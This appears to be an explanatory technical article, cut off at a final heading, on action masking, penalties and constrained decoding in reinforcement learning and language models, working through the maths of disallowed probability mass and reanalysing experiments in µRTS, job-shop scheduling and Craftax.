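# What Probability on Forbidden or Invalid Actions Reveals About a Trained Policy

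## How masks and filters hide part of a model's distribution

In machine learning, a policy is a model's rule for choosing actions. It gives every action a probability in each situation, and the system usually draws one action at random according to those probabilities. A program that plays a strategy game has a policy over the orders it can give its units. A language model is also a policy, with tokens (words and pieces of words) as its actions and the text so far as its situation.

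Designers often prevent a policy from taking some of the actions to which it assigns probability. Game software removes illegal moves before sampling one. A text generator writing a database query skips tokens that would break the syntax, and a chatbot's operator may discard answers that fail a safety check. The policy still assigns some probability to the blocked actions. Researchers have used this hidden probability as evidence of what a model would do without its restrictions, whether it has learned a rule, and what its tendencies are. The strength of that evidence depends heavily on how the model was trained. Some training methods directly adjust the probability of a disallowed action while others never change it, so the same probability can result from repeated correction or be left over from the network's random initial values.

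### Scores, probabilities and the part a mask removes

Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, describe the usual arrangement. The network computes an unnormalised score for each action, called a logit. A function called softmax then exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their sum:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\ell_a}}{\sum_b e^{\ell_b}}$$

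Here $s$ is the situation, $\ell_a$ is the logit of action $a$, and the sum runs over all actions. An exponential is never zero, so every action with a finite logit has nonzero probability.

An action mask changes this. Before the softmax, the software replaces the logit of each disallowed action with a huge negative number (Huang and Ontañón give −100,000,000 as an example), which sends its probability to practically zero. The remaining probabilities grow in proportion until they sum to one. If $A(s)$ is the set of permitted actions, the masked policy is

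$$\pi_{\text{mask}}(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\alpha(s)} \quad \text{for } a \in A(s), \qquad \alpha(s) = \sum_{b \in A(s)} \pi(b \mid s)$$

The quantity $\alpha(s)$ is the permitted mass. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, call it the feasible mass. The disallowed mass is whatever is missing from it:

$$D(s) = \sum_{b \notin A(s)} \pi(b \mid s) = 1 - \alpha(s)$$

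Take two policies that face the same four actions, with the fourth one masked. They differ only in the fourth logit.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 (masked) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy P: logits | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| P without the mask | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.64 |
| P with the mask | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Policy Q: logits | 2 | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| Q without the mask | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.004 |
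| Q with the mask | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0 |

P has a disallowed mass of about 0.64 and Q has one of about 0.004, but they behave identically under the mask. No number of observed actions can distinguish them, because the fourth logit cancels out of the masked formula. Changing that logit can move the disallowed mass anywhere between 0 and 1 without changing how often each allowed action is chosen.

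The extreme case is a mask that permits only one action. Reddy and colleagues discuss outputs in JSON, a standard notation for structured data, where the format may require an opening brace as the first token. The system then always prints a brace, whether the model gave it a probability of 0.9 or 0.0001.

Measuring the disallowed mass requires the model's scores from before the mask is applied. *Composable Decoding on the Probability Simplex* (2026) separates these scores from the decoding rule, which turns them into the distribution that the system samples from and may include a list of permitted tokens. In practice, figures from before and after the mask are easy to confuse. According to its user guide, vLLM, a program for running language models, returns raw log-probabilities by default, which it computes before adjustments such as banned-word lists. It computes processed log-probabilities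 after those adjustments, so they no longer include the mass the model put on a banned word.

### Which restrictions act in training and which at use

Masks can act during training or at test time. In reinforcement learning, the training program samples sequences of actions, called rollouts, and raises the probability of actions that led to reward. SB3 Contrib's *Maskable PPO*, a software version of the common training algorithm PPO, applies masks automatically during training and makes them optional at test time. Huang and Ontañón show that masking during training also zeroes the direct training signal to the masked logits.

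A penalty acts only during training. It leaves every action available but subtracts reward (or adds to the loss) when the policy picks a disallowed one, and training then lowers that action's probability. *VAM* (2026), a paper on training with restricted chess moves, explains that a finite penalty only makes disallowed moves unattractive, but as the penalty grows without limit, the best possible policy gives them zero probability, as a mask would. A trained policy only approximates the best one, so *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) classes safety penalties as soft constraints, which come with no formal guarantee. A disallowed action may keep some probability after such training, but training has directly lowered it.

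For language models, the usual mask is constrained decoding. At each step, software works out which tokens could still lead to an output that fits a given grammar or schema, and masks the rest. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) contrasts this with prompting and fine-tuning, which make a continuation more or less likely but do not rule it out. Constrained decoding normally runs only when the model is in use, and it does not change the model's weights. An exception is *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026), which also samples training rollouts under a grammar mask. It scores those rollouts with the unmasked probabilities because, as the four-action example shows, rescaling can give a high masked probability to a sequence whose unmasked probability is very low.

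An output filter checks the model's output after it is finished and blocks or replaces it if it fails. *Prompting Is Programming* (2022) describes the simplest version for text, which generates up to the end marker and then tests the constraints. The most similar methods in reinforcement learning are what Krasowski and colleagues call action replacement and action projection, where the policy picks freely and a safety layer replaces an unsafe action with a safe one before it reaches the environment. These layers often run during training too, whereas a chatbot filter usually runs only when the model is in use and doesn't change the model.

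Filters have one advantage for anyone curious about the hidden part, which is that they leave a record. Suppose a filter rejects action 4 and draws again until something permitted comes up. The visible frequencies are again 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 for both policies, but the filter's log will show it rejecting 64% of P's draws and 0.4% of Q's. (For whole texts the match between masking and redrawing breaks down, because masking token by token does not in general reproduce the model's distribution over valid texts, a point that *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) makes formally.)

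### Invalid actions and forbidden ones

Masks remove two different kinds of action, impossible ones and undesirable ones. *Applying Action Masking and Curriculum Learning Techniques to Improve Data Efficiency* (2024), on training agents to defend industrial computer systems, groups both in the phrase "undesirable or impossible actions", but it masks only impossible actions and leaves safety criteria to future work.

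An invalid action is one that the environment or the rules make impossible or without effect. Huang and Ontañón mention walking into a wall, and buying an item in the game Dota 2 without enough gold. Such actions exist mostly because engineers build networks with a fixed set of outputs, one for every action that is ever possible, while the actions possible at any moment vary. The full action set in one Dota 2 system contained 1,837,080 actions, and a random pick from a set that large will typically be invalid.

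A forbidden action is one that would work but that a designer has ruled out. An unsafe answer from a chatbot is forbidden in this sense, and so is a friendly "Ok" at the start of a reply that has to be pure JSON, although papers on constrained decoding call such tokens invalid. A forbidden action is therefore not necessarily harmful. Even safety masks can block safe actions. The ones that Krasowski and colleagues survey permit only actions that a checking procedure has verified as safe, and some safe actions fail verification. A high disallowed mass under such a mask may consist mostly of harmless choices.

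If a policy puts probability on an invalid action, it may not have learned how its environment works. The same doesn't follow for a forbidden action, because the designer may never have conveyed to the model that the action was unwanted.

### Three readings of the hidden probability

Read literally, a disallowed mass of 0.64 means that the policy would choose a disallowed action 64% of the time if the mask were removed. For one draw in the same situation, this is true by definition if the system samples in proportion to the probabilities, but many systems don't. A greedy system always takes the most probable action, so it would choose P's fourth action every time. If ninety disallowed actions had probability 0.01 each and one permitted action had the remaining 0.1, a greedy system would always choose the permitted action, even though the disallowed mass would be 0.9.

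The forecast also assumes that lifting the mask changes nothing else. *VAM* includes the mask in the policy's input, and many prompts to language models include the required format. Removing the restriction from the input too changes what the network is responding to, so the old logits no longer apply.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes the simple view that an object is disposed to do something in certain conditions if it would do it in those conditions. A standard counterexample is a fragile glass in packing material. The packing, called a "masker" in the literature, would keep the glass from breaking if struck, yet the glass still seems fragile. Some philosophers answer that the packed glass is disposed to break only when struck without the packing. That answer is the practical one for a trained policy. A model's disposition is what it would do, and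 how often, if a given restriction were lifted, so a claim about the disposition should name the restriction.

The rule-knowledge reading is a stronger claim than the forecast. It treats a low disallowed mass as a sign that the network has learned which actions are invalid, and a high mass as a sign that it hasn't. Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021), in *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, separate the two with a toy case. A model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with one of four verb forms. It gives the correct forms "are" and "exist" a total probability of 0.7, so a sample is right 70% of the time. But it ranks "exists" above "exist", so it gets only one of the two verbs right. The total predicts how often the model's output is correct, but it is a poor test of whether the model applies the agreement rule to verbs in general.

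Adding up many small probabilities distorts the test in the other direction. If there is one valid action and 1,000 invalid ones, each with a logit 8 points lower, the valid action is about 3,000 times as probable as any invalid one. That ratio suggests the policy has learned the rule well, yet the invalid actions still have a total probability of 0.25. Requiring that total to be zero would be unreasonable, and *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (2018) makes the same point about ungrammatical sentences. It requires only that, of two closely matched sentences, the grammatical one should get the higher probability.

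The matching is essential because probability depends on much besides validity. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, model the probability of a sentence as the product of how likely anyone is to express its message and whether the sentence expresses it grammatically. "He went to the store herself" may well be more probable than "Cordelia went to the store herself", because sentences about an unnamed man are much more common than sentences about a Cordelia. Ranking them this way does not mean a model has failed at grammar. Some doubt remains even with careful pairs. Ungrammatical sentences are also rare in training data, and *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether a difference in probability tracks grammaticality or rarity. In a game, a matched pair would be the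 same move in two nearly identical positions, legal in one and illegal in the other.

Finally, a researcher may take the mass as a sign of a tendency or preference. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) uses "propensity" to mean a systematic tendency to produce a particular behaviour, and distinguishes it from capability. On this reading, the disallowed mass should stay high across many situations, and even when the model is plainly able to do the permitted thing instead. One measurement cannot establish either. It also cannot show how strong the preference is, because softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Subtracting 3 from all four of P's logits leaves every probability unchanged, so a mass of 0.64 may mean that the fourth action is attractive or that the other three are poor.

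Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give an example that suggests a better measurement. A system biased toward red must choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100, a slight bias is enough to make it fail when the blue pot holds $101, but only a strong bias will when the blue pot holds $200. Making the disallowed action progressively worse in the same way, and measuring how fast its probability falls, would be more informative than any single figure. They also object to scores that average over whatever situations a test happens to contain, and average disallowed mass is such a score.

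The origin of a logit doesn't matter for forecasting what a policy will do without its mask, because a value left over from random initialization affects the unmasked policy as much as a trained one. It nearly settles whether the other two readings are justified. If training never gave the network a reason to lower an invalid action's logit, high probability on that action is not evidence that the network failed to learn a rule it was taught, and it is weak evidence of a preference.

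### From one choice to a whole sequence

Even when the disallowed mass is small, the chance of taking a disallowed action at least once grows with the number of steps. If the disallowed mass is $D$ at every step, an unmasked policy gets through $T$ steps without a disallowed action with probability $(1-D)^T$. Policy Q's disallowed mass is only 0.004, but over 100 steps it would take the fourth action at least once with probability 0.36, and by about 155 steps that probability passes one half. Policy P would get through five steps without a disallowed action in fewer than one in a hundred attempts.

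$D$ varies in real policies, and Reddy and colleagues give the general form. The unmasked probability of a permitted sequence is its masked probability multiplied by the permitted mass at each step. If the permitted mass is 0.5 at each of ten steps, the sequence is about a thousand times less probable without the mask than with it. Removing the mask therefore lowers the sequence's log-probability by the sum of $\log(1/\alpha)$ over the steps, where $\alpha$ is the permitted mass at each step.

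This calculation works only up to the first disallowed action. Until then, an unmasked run passes only through situations that a masked run could also have reached, so measurements taken under the mask can predict when that action will come. What happens next depends on the action. If it is invalid and the environment ignores it, the policy wastes a turn and faces the same situation again. A policy that samples will eventually draw a valid action, but a greedy policy whose top choice is invalid will repeat it forever unless something else in its input changes.

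A forbidden action that takes effect is more troublesome, because it can lead to situations that the policy never met in training. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain that a policy's observations depend on its earlier actions, which violates the usual statistical assumption of independent draws from one fixed source. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) states a well-known bound for imitation learning, in which a policy learns by copying an expert. A learner that errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each of $H$ steps can fall short of the expert by an amount on the order of $\min\{H, \varepsilon H^2\}$. The $H^2$ appears because the chance of at least one error is about $\varepsilon H$, and one error can affect up to $H$ steps. With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps,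 the learner makes one error on average, which is enough for the bound to allow a total loss.

The theorem concerns copying an expert, not acting under a mask, but the mechanism carries over. The 2020 paper points out that at states the learner never visited, it has no information about what the expert would do and must in effect act arbitrarily. A policy masked throughout training never visits states that only disallowed actions lead to, so it may be in the same position if it takes such an action once the mask is removed. Disallowed mass measured beforehand will not predict what the policy does next. Finding that out requires running it with the mask off.

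## A strategy-game agent tested after its mask was removed

Huang and Ontañón trained agents with an action mask in µRTS, a minimal real-time strategy game for AI research, then tested them without it. The agents still earned a good part of their former reward, and the researchers concluded that agents can keep useful behaviour from masked training even when no mask is available. A later team repeated the experiment on maps of the same four sizes and got much worse results. Masked training does little to the scores of the actions it hides, which makes the disagreement less puzzling.

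### Why a masked logit gets no gradient

After each sampled action, a policy gradient method such as PPO works out how the log-probability of that action depends on every logit, multiplies the answer by the return that followed, and shifts the logits accordingly. For a softmax policy the dependence is simple:

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi(a)}{\partial \ell_i} = \mathbf{1}[i = a] - \pi(i)$$

The sampled action's logit gets one minus its own probability. Every other logit gets minus its own probability.

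Huang and Ontañón give an example with four actions, $a_0$ to $a_3$, whose logits are all 1, so each has probability 0.25. The reward is always +1. If the agent draws $a_0$, the gradient is (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25). Rewarding $a_0$ therefore lowers the logits of the other three actions, although the agent tried none of them.

If $a_2$ is invalid, the mask gives the other three actions probability 0.33 each, and drawing $a_0$ gives the gradient (0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33). The entry for $a_2$ is zero because the masked policy does not depend on $\ell_2$. For the same reason, a loss that uses only masked probabilities has the same value for policies P and Q in the earlier four-action table.

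*Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (Lassoued, Lier and Schwung, 2026) derives the same result and points out an odd consequence. Training lowers the logit of a valid action that turns out badly but does not lower the logit of an invalid action, so the invalid action can end up with the higher logit.

Huang and Ontañón prove that the update is the true policy gradient of the masked policy, even though the mask seems to come from outside the policy. In any given situation, the mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, and so is the softmax that follows. The masked policy is therefore a differentiable function of the network's parameters, as the policy gradient theorem requires. The proof does not show how well the unmasked policy would play.

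### What sets the hidden value instead

The loss leaves a masked logit undetermined, but the network still computes some number for it. In the µRTS agents, the last layer calculates each logit from 128 shared features $h(s)$:

$$\ell_k(s) = w_k \cdot h(s) + b_k$$

The weights $w_k$ and the bias $b_k$ belong to action $k$ alone, so they get no update from any state in which the mask covers $k$. If the mask covers $k$ throughout training, they keep their random initial values. The logit can still change, because training on other actions changes $h(s)$.

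Many actions are valid in some situations and masked in others. In µRTS the agent selects a unit by picking the map cell it stands on, so a cell is a valid choice while the agent's worker is there. Training then adjusts that cell's weights, and the same weights determine the cell's logit after the worker has left. Whether the logit drops depends on how much the features differ between the two situations. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, note that under a mask, the part of the network that computes these features gets no training signal to separate valid situations from invalid ones. A masked logit may still end up low as a side effect of something else the network learned.

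### The harvesting experiment

Huang and Ontañón's agents controlled the units in the top left of the map. In games of at most 200 steps, they earned one point when a worker harvested a resource and another when the worker returned it to the base. Each action had eight components: the unit to command, the type of action, five parameters such as the direction of a move, and a target to attack. Usually only two units, the base and one worker, were valid choices, but the number of cells to choose from grew from 16 on the smallest map to 576 on the largest.

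The mask covered only the choice of unit and attack target. Even with the mask, agents could pick the wrong parameters for their chosen action type, so training acted on those mistakes. Removing the mask exposes untrained logits in two of the action's eight components and leaves the other six unchanged.

Each agent trained with PPO for 500,000 steps, with four random seeds for every map and setting. Some agents trained with the mask and were also evaluated with it removed. Others trained without a mask and lost 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 point of reward for each invalid action. The rest trained with naive masking, the paper's term for sampling actions with the mask but computing the update without it. The returns below are averages over the last ten episodes and the four seeds.

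| | 4×4 | 10×10 | 16×16 | 24×24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return with the mask | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Return after removing the mask | 33.5 | 25.9 | 17.3 | 17.4 |
| Return with naive masking | 59.6 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 38.5 |
| Best return among the four penalties | 40.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Invalid unit selections per episode, mask removed | 64 | 129 | 165 | 150 |
| Chance that a random cell holds a valid unit | 12.5% | 2% | 0.8% | 0.35% |

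Masking scaled well, though not perfectly, to larger maps. Masked agents found their first reward within 250 to 400 steps on every map. The paper says they needed roughly 12% of training to reach a return of 40 on all maps, but its results table shows that share rising from 8.7% on the smallest map to 18.4% on the largest.

Small penalties worked on the 4×4 map, where a penalty of 0.01 matched the mask but a penalty of 1 produced no return. No penalty setting averaged more than one point on the three larger maps. The slowest penalised agents on the 10×10 map took 3.43% of training, about 17,000 steps, to find a first reward. (The paper's text gives this figure for the 0.01 penalty, but the table lists it under the penalty of 1.) Slow exploration can't fully explain these poor results, because penalised agents on the 16×16 map found their first reward after about 2,200 steps and still learned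 almost nothing from it. Zabounidis and colleagues propose that agents also do poorly because training without a mask suppresses actions even in situations where they would be valid.

The penalised agents did learn to avoid invalid actions. With penalties of 0.01 and 0.1 on the larger maps, they almost never selected an invalid unit, so their disallowed mass for the choice of unit must have been close to zero. Training had pushed it down, which was a good sign that the agents had learned which units they could command. But the low mass was not evidence that they could play, since they also harvested almost nothing.

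### What the agents did with the mask off

After the mask was removed, agents trained with it on the largest map selected an invalid cell in about 150 of their 200 steps and a unit that wasn't theirs in about one more. They chose a valid unit in the remaining 49 steps, or roughly 24%, so their average disallowed mass for the choice of unit was about 0.76. A random choice would have been valid 0.35% of the time. Agents trained on this map with neither mask nor penalty did little better than random, selecting invalid cells in 198 of 200 steps. Masked training had clearly moved a lot of probability onto valid units.

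Training could have done so without teaching the network anything about the invalid cells. Suppose all 576 cell logits start at zero, and the network learns to command the worker, raising the logit of the worker's cell to 5.2. The total probability of the valid units then climbs from 0.35% to about 24%, close to the observed share, even though the logits of the 574 invalid cells are still zero. Real networks are messier, but the arithmetic shows that a sharp preference among the permitted actions lowers the disallowed mass by itself. It also fits the decline on larger maps, where more unchanged logits share the probability with the preferred cell.

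The unmasked agents also benefited because µRTS discards invalid actions, so an agent loses only a step when it chooses one. An agent that picks a valid unit a quarter of the time can therefore carry out its trained strategy at about a quarter of the speed, and a return of 17.4 is what one might expect from a competent harvester with 49 usable steps.

Huang and Ontañón also say that the unmasked agents did significantly better than agents trained with penalties. This is true on the three larger maps, but on the 4×4 map the agents trained with the 0.01 penalty scored 40 points and the unmasked agents scored 33.5.

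The more serious challenge comes from Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Use of Invalid Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning*. They used the same environment setup, again with four seeds, and trained for 1,000,000 steps. When they removed the mask from ordinarily masked agents, the agents worked slightly on the 4×4 map and earned no reward on the others. In the team's public run log, *Drhou's workspace*, the ordinarily masked agents have evaluation returns of 15.6, 1.8, 8.1 and 3.0 on the 4×4 map, an average of about 7, compared with the 33.5 that Huang and Ontañón found.

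Hou and colleagues blame the masked gradient, which optimises only the masked policy. That explains why an agent may fail without its mask, but it applies equally to Huang and Ontañón's agents, which did not fail. Longer training may have let the hidden logits drift further, or small differences in the code may have mattered. Neither paper tests these explanations. Because the hidden logits are undetermined, a gap of this size between replications is not surprising.

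The errors in the log also look like leftovers, because the most common type varied by seed. With three of the seeds, the agent mostly selected units that belonged to someone else, between 122 and 183 times per episode. With the fourth, it mostly selected cells without a valid unit, 122 times compared with 56 for units that belonged to someone else. If the networks had learned a common misconception about the game, we would expect the same kind of error each time.

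Huang and Ontañón's claim therefore holds for their own runs but can't be relied on for masked training in general. An agent may keep working without its mask, but the training loss does not optimize for this.

### Naive masking and the hidden probability

Under naive masking, the update changes the invalid logits again. In the four-action example, the agent still cannot draw $a_2$, but the gradient after drawing $a_0$ is back to (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25), so the logit of $a_2$ goes down.

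The exact difference from ordinary masking follows from the definition of the masked policy. Since $\pi_{\text{mask}}(a \mid s) = \pi(a \mid s)/\alpha(s)$, where $\alpha(s)$ is the permitted mass,

$$\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s) = \nabla \log \pi_{\text{mask}}(a \mid s) + \nabla \log \alpha(s)$$

PPO multiplies this by the advantage, an estimate of how much better the action turned out than expected, so the naive update is the ordinary masked update plus the advantage times $\nabla \log \alpha(s)$. Hou and colleagues prove an equivalent formula and conclude that naive masking optimises the masked and unmasked policies at once, by earning reward and reducing the probability of invalid actions.

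That overstates the extra term's effect, because the term changes sign. After an action that did worse than expected, it lowers the permitted mass and pushes probability towards the invalid actions. If the advantage estimates were exact, the term would average to zero in every situation, because $\nabla \log \alpha(s)$ is the same whichever valid action the agent draws and advantages average to zero over those draws. In practice, some downward pressure on invalid actions remains because PPO reuses each batch of data for several updates. Once the first update has shifted the policy towards the better actions, the average becomes positive. This pressure is weaker and less direct than a second objective would supply.

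Huang and Ontañón found that naive masking produced a far higher KL divergence, a measure of how much the policy's probability distribution changed between updates, than any other setting. They took this as a warning that naive masking might struggle on harder tasks. A likely reason for the high values is that the unmasked distribution has much further to move. On the 24×24 map, raising the total probability of valid actions from 0.35% to 90% adds about 5.6 to the log-probability of each one, even if the agent's preferences among them don't change. Under ordinary masking, this shift would not add to the KL divergence. PPO limits how much an update can gain from changing the probability of a sampled action, but naive masking never samples invalid actions, so the limit doesn't apply to them directly.

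A high KL divergence therefore doesn't prove that the agent's visible behaviour was erratic. Naive agents did learn more slowly on the larger maps, though. They needed 31% of training to reach a return of 40 on the 16×16 map and 49% on the 24×24 map, against 11% and 18% with the ordinary mask. In the paper's table, their returns are the best only on the 4×4 map, where the agents learned to cross to the other side for additional resources. Their returns tie with those of ordinary masking on two maps and fall slightly short on the largest, although the paper's text calls them the best on almost all maps.

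Huang and Ontañón did not test naive agents without the mask, but Hou and colleagues did and report that the agents kept a return of roughly 30. In drhou's log, returns on the 4×4 map varied widely across the four seeds, at 33, 33, 18.4 and 1.1. All four agents still selected other players' or neutral units more than 130 times per episode. The comparison with the other masked runs is also confounded, because those runs had an entropy bonus (a reward for keeping the policy varied) and these did not.

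A third update method, off-policy masking, did much better. It also samples with the mask and optimises the unmasked policy, but it corrects for the mismatch by dividing the action's current unmasked probability by the masked probability that produced the sample. PPO normally compares new and old versions of one policy, so this ratio starts at 1, but here it starts at the permitted mass, which may be far lower. When the ratio is that low, PPO's clipping rule discards the gradient from actions that did worse than expected and keeps the gradient from those that did better. Every remaining update then raises the unmasked probability of a valid action and lowers the probability of all other actions, including invalid ones.

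With the mask removed, all four off-policy agents on the 4×4 map scored between 39.7 and 40. They made 27 to 30 invalid selections per episode, compared with 164 to 195 for the ordinarily masked agents. Their counts of each kind of error were also similar across seeds, unlike those of the ordinarily masked agents. The hidden probabilities depend much less on the seed once training acts on them.

The correction can make training unstable when the permitted mass shrinks, because the ratio shrinks towards zero with it. Doherty, Beghelli and Toni (2026) encountered this problem in *Graph Transformers and Stabilized Reinforcement Learning* when training a model to route traffic through optical networks. In their larger problems, the model chose among roughly 200 actions, of which typically 1–5% were valid under heavy load. They added a loss of $-\log \alpha(s)$, which grows without limit as the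 permitted mass approaches zero. They also reduced the weight of situations where the permitted mass was no better than a random policy's, and ignored situations with too few valid actions to offer a real choice. Without the reduced weighting, training on one of two large networks improved at first and then collapsed.

When Doherty and colleagues went back to ordinary masking, training failed to converge on either network. They infer that their model needs off-policy masking to learn useful features. But they removed one component at a time from a system whose other parts they had designed around off-policy masking. Ordinary masking also reached full returns in µRTS, so the failure may be due more to that combination of parts than to ordinary masking. Language-model training with truncated sampling has a related mismatch between the distribution that generates the data and the one used to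 compute the update.

### Masks against penalties in later work

In most later experiments, masks also trained better agents than penalties did, though the gap was smaller on easy problems. In Hou and colleagues' runs, agents trained with a penalty of 0.01 scored more than 30 points on the 4×4 and 10×10 maps, and they beat ordinary masking on the 4×4 map. Huang and Ontañón's agents scored 0.5 points on the 10×10 map with the same penalty and half as many training steps, so some of their failures may have come from too little training. The penalty still did poorly on the two largest maps. Zabounidis and colleagues cite this study to support their statement that masking wins by more than 50%, but this is true only of the hard maps.

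Hou and colleagues also found that the larger penalty of 0.1 led to fewer invalid actions and less reward. On the 4×4 map, the agent trained with this penalty scored 40 with three seeds and 0 with the fourth. Huang and Ontañón's average of exactly 30 for the same setting is consistent with the same split. An average over four seeds can therefore hide that a penalty worked perfectly in most runs and failed completely in one.

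Lassoued and colleagues compared masked and unmasked training on a scheduling problem with 15 jobs and 15 machines. Reward rose steadily with the mask but fluctuated and ended lower without it. When an unmasked agent made an invalid choice, the software replaced it with a random valid one. The researchers used no penalty, partly because penalties would have lowered the measured reward and made the masked agent look better than it was. The experiment supports masking over training with neither a mask nor a penalty, but it does not show how masking compares with a well-tuned penalty.

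They also object that an agent trained with an ordinary mask never learns the mask and depends on it permanently. Their proposed remedy adds the disallowed mass itself to the loss, multiplied by a fixed positive coefficient:

$$L_{\text{inv}} = \lambda \sum_{a \notin A(s)} \pi(a \mid s)$$

Unlike the extra term in naive masking, this one always lowers the probability of invalid actions, however well the sampled action did. It also works when the agent never tries an invalid action, whereas a reward penalty acts only after it has. Lassoued and colleagues expect the network to learn the scheduling rules this way and rely less on the mask, but their ablation doesn't test this because it compares only masked with unmasked training.

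They use this loss only for the rules of the scheduling problem. For machine breakdowns, which come from outside the system, they keep an ordinary mask because they think an agent gains nothing by learning to reproduce it. After such training, a high probability of sending a job to a broken machine might reflect only that this is the best choice whenever the machine is running, so it would not mean that the agent had failed to learn something.

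## Rarely valid actions in Craftax and MiniHack

The logits of masked actions get no direct training. Training without a mask does correct them, but Zabounidis and colleagues argue that when an action is useless everywhere an agent has been, training also lowers its probability in places where it would work. This effect, which they call valid action suppression, is most harmful for actions that are rarely valid but necessary, such as climbing down a staircase or opening a door.

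They tested the idea in three games. Craftax is a survival game that Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) built for research and describe in *Craftax*. The player gathers materials, makes tools, fights monsters and works down through nine floors. The player can attempt any of 43 actions at any time, but an attempt without the right materials or location just uses up a step. Typically only 5 to 8 actions are valid at once. Craftax-Classic is a smaller version with one floor and 17 actions. In MiniHack Corridor-5, an agent with 11 actions earns one point for reaching a staircase through doors and corridors.

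### From the corridor to the staircase

In a simple example, an agent moves along a corridor with a staircase at the far end. It has four actions (right, left, wait and descend), and descending works only on the staircase. As in the µRTS agents, the network computes each logit from shared features $h(s)$ and the action's own weights. All logits start at zero, so every action has probability 0.25 in every state.

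In the corridor only "right" makes progress. Suppose training there raises its logit by 6 and lowers the other three by 2 each. Training makes these changes through the weights, so the logits at the staircase move as well, by an amount that depends on how similar the two places are in the network's features. If the two feature vectors have length 1 and a dot product of 0.8, the staircase logits move 0.8 times as far, to 4.8 for "right" and −1.6 for the others. The probability of descending on the staircase is then

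$$\frac{e^{-1.6}}{e^{4.8} + 3e^{-1.6}} \approx 0.0017$$

The agent has never stood on the staircase. When it gets there, it will try descending about once in 600 steps.

Zabounidis and colleagues prove a general bound under two conditions. The dominance condition requires that, at every state the agent visits, the action is invalid and worth less than the best valid action by some margin. The alignment condition requires the features of the unvisited state to overlap with a weighted average of the features of visited states. Then

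$$\pi_T(a \mid s^*) \le \frac{e^{-K_T}}{n}, \qquad K_T = \sum_{\tau=0}^{T-1} \kappa_\tau, \qquad \kappa_\tau = \eta\, h(s^*) \cdot \mathbb{E}_s\big[\pi_\tau(a \mid s)\,|A_\tau(s,a)|\,h(s)\big]$$

Here $s^*$ is the unvisited state where action $a$ is valid, $n$ is the number of actions, $T$ is the number of gradient steps so far and $\eta$ is the learning rate. $A_\tau(s,a)$ is the action's advantage at step $\tau$, and the average is over the states the policy visits at that step. Step $\tau$ lowers the action's logit at $s^*$ by $\kappa_\tau$, so $K_T$ is the total drop. The alignment condition is that $\kappa_\tau$ is positive.

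The proof starts from the expected change in an action's logit at a visited state, which is proportional to the action's probability times its advantage. This change is negative for a bad action, and the shared features lower the action's logit at $s^*$ too. The changes in all $n$ logits sum to zero in every state, so their exponentials add up to at least $n$, which gives the denominator of the bound. In the corridor example, $K_T$ is 1.6 and the bound is 0.05, about thirty times the actual probability, because the bound ignores the rise in the logit of "right".

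The dominance condition is too weak for this proof, which requires the invalid action to be worse than the policy's average choice, not just worse than the best valid action. Suppose an agent next to lava can walk away (worth 1), walk into the lava (worth −10) or attempt something invalid and stay put (worth 0). If it picks each a third of the time, the average value is −3, so the invalid action has an advantage of +3 and training raises its logit. The appendix derives a negative advantage from the dominance condition, but one inequality in the derivation is reversed. The rest of the proof works if the condition requires the invalid action to be worse than average, as it is in the corridor.

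Zabounidis and colleagues also write that suppression grows exponentially with training steps, but the bound is exponential in $K_T$, not in the number of steps. Each $\kappa_\tau$ contains the action's current probability at visited states, so the downward push weakens as that probability falls. In the simplest case, with a single visited state and small steps, $K_T$ grows no faster than the logarithm of $T$, so the bound falls no faster than $1/T$. PPO's updates differ from this idealised gradient and may suppress actions faster, but the theorem doesn't show that they do.

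An entropy bonus rewards varied choices, but it can leave rare actions with almost no guaranteed probability. The preprint derives a floor of $\exp(-r_{\max}/(\beta(1-\gamma)))$ on the action's probability, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $\beta$ the weight of the bonus and $\gamma$ the discount factor. With the settings for the largest network ($\beta = 0.002$, $\gamma = 0.999$) and a Craftax achievement worth 8 points, the exponent is −4,000,000, so the floor is effectively zero. In the abstract of the conference version, Zabounidis and colleagues call the bonus "reactive rather than preventive", because it makes no direct update at states the agent hasn't visited.

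Masking stops training in the corridor from lowering the logit of "descend", but the raised logit of "right" still carries over to the staircase. Suppose masked training raises "right" by 6 and lowers "left" and "wait" by 3 each. If all four actions are valid on the staircase, the probability of descending there is 0.008, which is five times the unmasked figure but far below the 0.25 of a uniform policy. If a wall behind the staircase makes "right" invalid, the probability is 0.85.

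### Suppression and recovery in the games

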